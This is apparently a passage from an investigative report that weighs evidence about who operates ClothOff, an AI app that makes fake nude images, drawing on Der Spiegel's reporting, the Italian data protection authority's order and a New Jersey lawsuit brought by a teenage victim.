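In the same report, nine months after the Guardian's article, Kolina Koltai of Bellingcat said it was still unclear who was running ClothOff. She had investigated the app for longer than almost anyone and had probably read the Guardian's findings. She may only have meant that the site hides its owners, since she went on to complain about its lack of transparency. CBS may also have left out names on legal advice. Even so, her remark is a reason not to treat the question as settled in 2024.

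Koltai also told CBS that ClothOff looked nothing like the work of "some guy in a basement" and that she thought this was "not the first time" its operators had "set up a complex network". If she is right, the operators may have left traces in older businesses, where they had less reason to hide. A shared server or payment account from before 2023 could reveal more than anything on ClothOff's current site.

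### Der Spiegel's database and former employee

The German magazine Der Spiegel reported on ClothOff in December 2024 and again in July 2025, in *Using AI to Humiliate Women*. Its reporters had an improperly secured database that outsiders could read and a former employee's account of the business, neither of which Bellingcat or Chiu had described. The database pointed to four central people.

It is not clear whether Der Spiegel's four include Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva. After the July article, Indicator and New Jersey 101.5 covered the lawsuit against the siblings, but neither connected them with the four.

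If the siblings are among the four, the database would strongly support the Guardian's findings, even if the reporters searched it for names they already knew, because the Guardian did not write the entries. The reporters could still have read too much into entries about people they already suspected. If the siblings are not among the four, the two newsrooms may have found different parts of the same organisation, or one of them may have mistaken staff for owners.

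The database's value as evidence also depends largely on whether it held payment records or only a list of contacts. A former employee can fill some of the gaps by describing who gave orders. But staff in a secretive business may know their managers only by nicknames, and former employees sometimes hold a grudge.

Der Spiegel, like the Guardian, placed ClothOff's staff in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. This independently confirms the location only if the magazine learned it from the database or the employee rather than from the Guardian.

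The magazine put ClothOff's annual budget at about €3 million, more than 50 times the revenue that Datreal lists for BS Europe, the company named on ClothOff's main site in February 2024. The gap is consistent with Serhii Cheromush's claim that BS Europe never took money from ClothOff's users. The comparison is rough, because the figures may cover different years and a budget measures spending, not income.

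Der Spiegel also reported that ClothOff had bought at least ten rival services and planned to expand its marketing in Germany, Britain, France and Spain. The purchases make it harder to trace who runs the apps. When two nudify apps share a payment account, the same people may have built both, or ClothOff may have bought the second one. If ClothOff bought it, the original developer's name could stay in old records long after the sale. Records of the purchases would be valuable evidence because they might show who controlled ClothOff's spending.

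A ClothOff spokesperson issued a denial, but it is hard to give it much weight because nobody outside the company can tell whom the spokesperson was speaking for. A denial from a named owner, supported by documents, would be more credible.

### A company in the British Virgin Islands

Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened investigation into AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3* reports that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating another company, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd, on 6 August 2025. The Garante called it the operator of ClothOff and sent it a formal request for information.

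On 1 October the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order against the company. According to Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*, the company is based in the British Virgin Islands. The Garante declared that ClothOff was handling personal data unlawfully and immediately restricted its use of Italian users' data. Data protection law applies because a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, even when a stranger uploads it.

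The order rests on three provisions of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority imposed temporary restriction on processing*. Article 5(1)(a) requires a company to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and Article 5(2) requires it to be able to prove that it does so. Article 25 requires it to build data protection into the service from the start.

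The Garante found that ClothOff had no age restrictions or system for checking consent, and did not tell people that AI had made the pictures, according to datenschutz notizen's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders an immediate stop to deepfake app*. These findings are the best official evidence against ClothOff's statement later that month about its safeguards, because they describe the app in 2025 rather than 2023. But they came from an urgent assessment, and the Garante may not have tested the software itself.

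The Garante's interest in ClothOff probably did not come from the Guardian, since Italian media had recently reported a surge in the misuse of such tools, according to datenschutz notizen. The order is also against a company, so the Garante did not need to decide whether the siblings or anyone else controlled the company.

It is less clear how the Garante connected the company with ClothOff. EU law requires a website to tell users which company handles their data, so the Garante may simply have taken the name from ClothOff's own pages. Those pages had already given at least two other names, one with a false address. A reply from the company accepting that it ran ClothOff would be much better evidence, but it is unclear whether the Garante ever received one. In July 2026, the Garante still described the company as the app's operator and the restriction as provisional (Garante Privacy, 2026).

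| Date | Company named as ClothOff's owner or operator | Source of the name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | BS Europe OÜ, Estonia | ClothOff's main site |
| December 2024 | Grupo Digital, with an address in Argentina | ClothOff's site |
| 2025 | Sol Ecom Inc., Florida | David Chiu's amended complaint, "on information and belief" |
| From August 2025 | AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd, British Virgin Islands | The Garante, and later the New Jersey complaint |

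ClothOff may have changed hands during this period, but such frequent changes look more like the use of shell companies.

### The New Jersey suit

The teenager who sued ClothOff in October 2025 had already sued a classmate over the same picture. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that she at first only wanted to know what had happened and which images the boys had used. But the first suit included claims under federal child pornography laws, so people invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to give evidence against oneself. After that, Vogt said, it became "extremely difficult to get information out of anybody".

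He and John Langford, of a media law clinic at Yale, then sued the app. The main defendants are AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 and the two siblings. Companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination in American courts, so if this one took part in the case, it could not withhold its records on that ground. Those records might show who owns it and who pays its staff.

According to India Weekly, the suit also names Telegram as a "nominal defendant" because it hosted bots that gave people access to ClothOff. A nominal defendant is generally a party that the plaintiff does not accuse of the main wrong but needs in the case, often so that a court order will bind it. Telegram could remove ClothOff's bots, and the lawyers could ask it for records of the accounts behind them.

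Public accounts of the complaint give no sign that it contains evidence about the siblings that the Guardian did not have. New Jersey 101.5 reports that the lawyers included a TikTok advertisement from November 2023 and an account of the Spanish case. The complaint also alleges that Telegram bots promoted ClothOff's images to hundreds of thousands of people, and that other nudify apps use ClothOff's software. This material concerns what ClothOff did and how it found customers, and does not connect the siblings with the app or with the company in the British Virgin Islands.

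Indicator mentions the Guardian's investigation immediately after listing the defendants, so the newspaper is a likely source for the siblings' names. The allegation has some weight because American lawyers must make reasonable inquiries before signing a complaint. But those inquiries can include a newspaper article, and lawyers do not have to set out all their evidence when they first sue. For now, the lawsuit can't be counted as a separate source for the siblings' role.

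### Serving papers in Minsk and Tortola

According to Indicator, the biggest obstacle to the New Jersey case is the defendants' location. An American court normally cannot rule against people until they have formally received the court papers, a step called service. Under an international treaty, the Hague Service Convention, the plaintiff sends the papers to an authority in the other country, which delivers them. Belarus has joined the treaty, but the treaty does not apply when the defendant's address is unknown, so the lawyers need the siblings' address, not just their city.

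The company should be easier to serve, because the British Virgin Islands require every company to have a registered agent there who can receive court papers. If the usual methods fail, a federal judge can allow others, such as email, unless an international agreement forbids them.

Even if the defendants are served, they could ignore the case. A default judgment would then treat the complaint's factual allegations as admitted, and the teenager could win without a court examining the evidence that Babichau and Babicheva run ClothOff. A judgment against the siblings might therefore be mistaken for confirmation of the Guardian's finding.

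A default judgment could still help the teenager. She wants the court to have the site taken offline and all its content deleted. According to TechSpot's *Teen sues ClothOff developer over fake nude images*, she says she lives in "constant fear" that the fake image of her is online, and alleges that ClothOff uses pictures of her and her classmates to train its AI. Belarusian courts have no treaty obligation to enforce an American judgment, so an order would probably have more effect on American companies that host the site or handle its payments.

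### The suits and the app in 2026

The family was still fighting the case in January 2026, when New Jersey 101.5 reported on it. It is unclear whether the lawyers have since served the siblings, whether the company has replied, or whether the San Francisco court has ruled on Sol Ecom's alleged ownership of ClothOff.

In July 2026, Chiu also sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps in their stores, as reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026). "Ordered" is too strong, because a cease-and-desist letter is a demand from a lawyer. The letters are separate from the 2024 suit and may have little effect on ClothOff, whose customers mostly use its website.

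ClothOff was still available in January 2026, after the Italian order and the New Jersey suit, but it had lost some of its outlets. Telegram told reporters that its rules forbid clothes-removing tools, and TechSpot reported that ClothOff was no longer on the platform. New Jersey 101.5 reported that X, Discord, Google and YouTube had also banned it.

ClothOff's traffic may have fallen since the Guardian's investigation, but the figures are hard to compare. TechSpot reports that ClothOff had more than 4 million visitors a month at the time of the investigation. Indicator reported 1.98 million visits in October 2025, counting only the main domain. This excludes visits to any rival services that ClothOff had bought, so the operators' total audience could have grown even if traffic to the main site fell.

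Bans by social media companies also leave customers with many ways to reach such tools. ISD found in 2026 that mainstream platforms had sent more than 5.7 million visits to sites and apps with nudify tools. YouTube sent the most, at 1.82 million, followed by X with 1.3 million. Both had banned ClothOff, although ISD does not report how many of those visits, if any, went to ClothOff's website.
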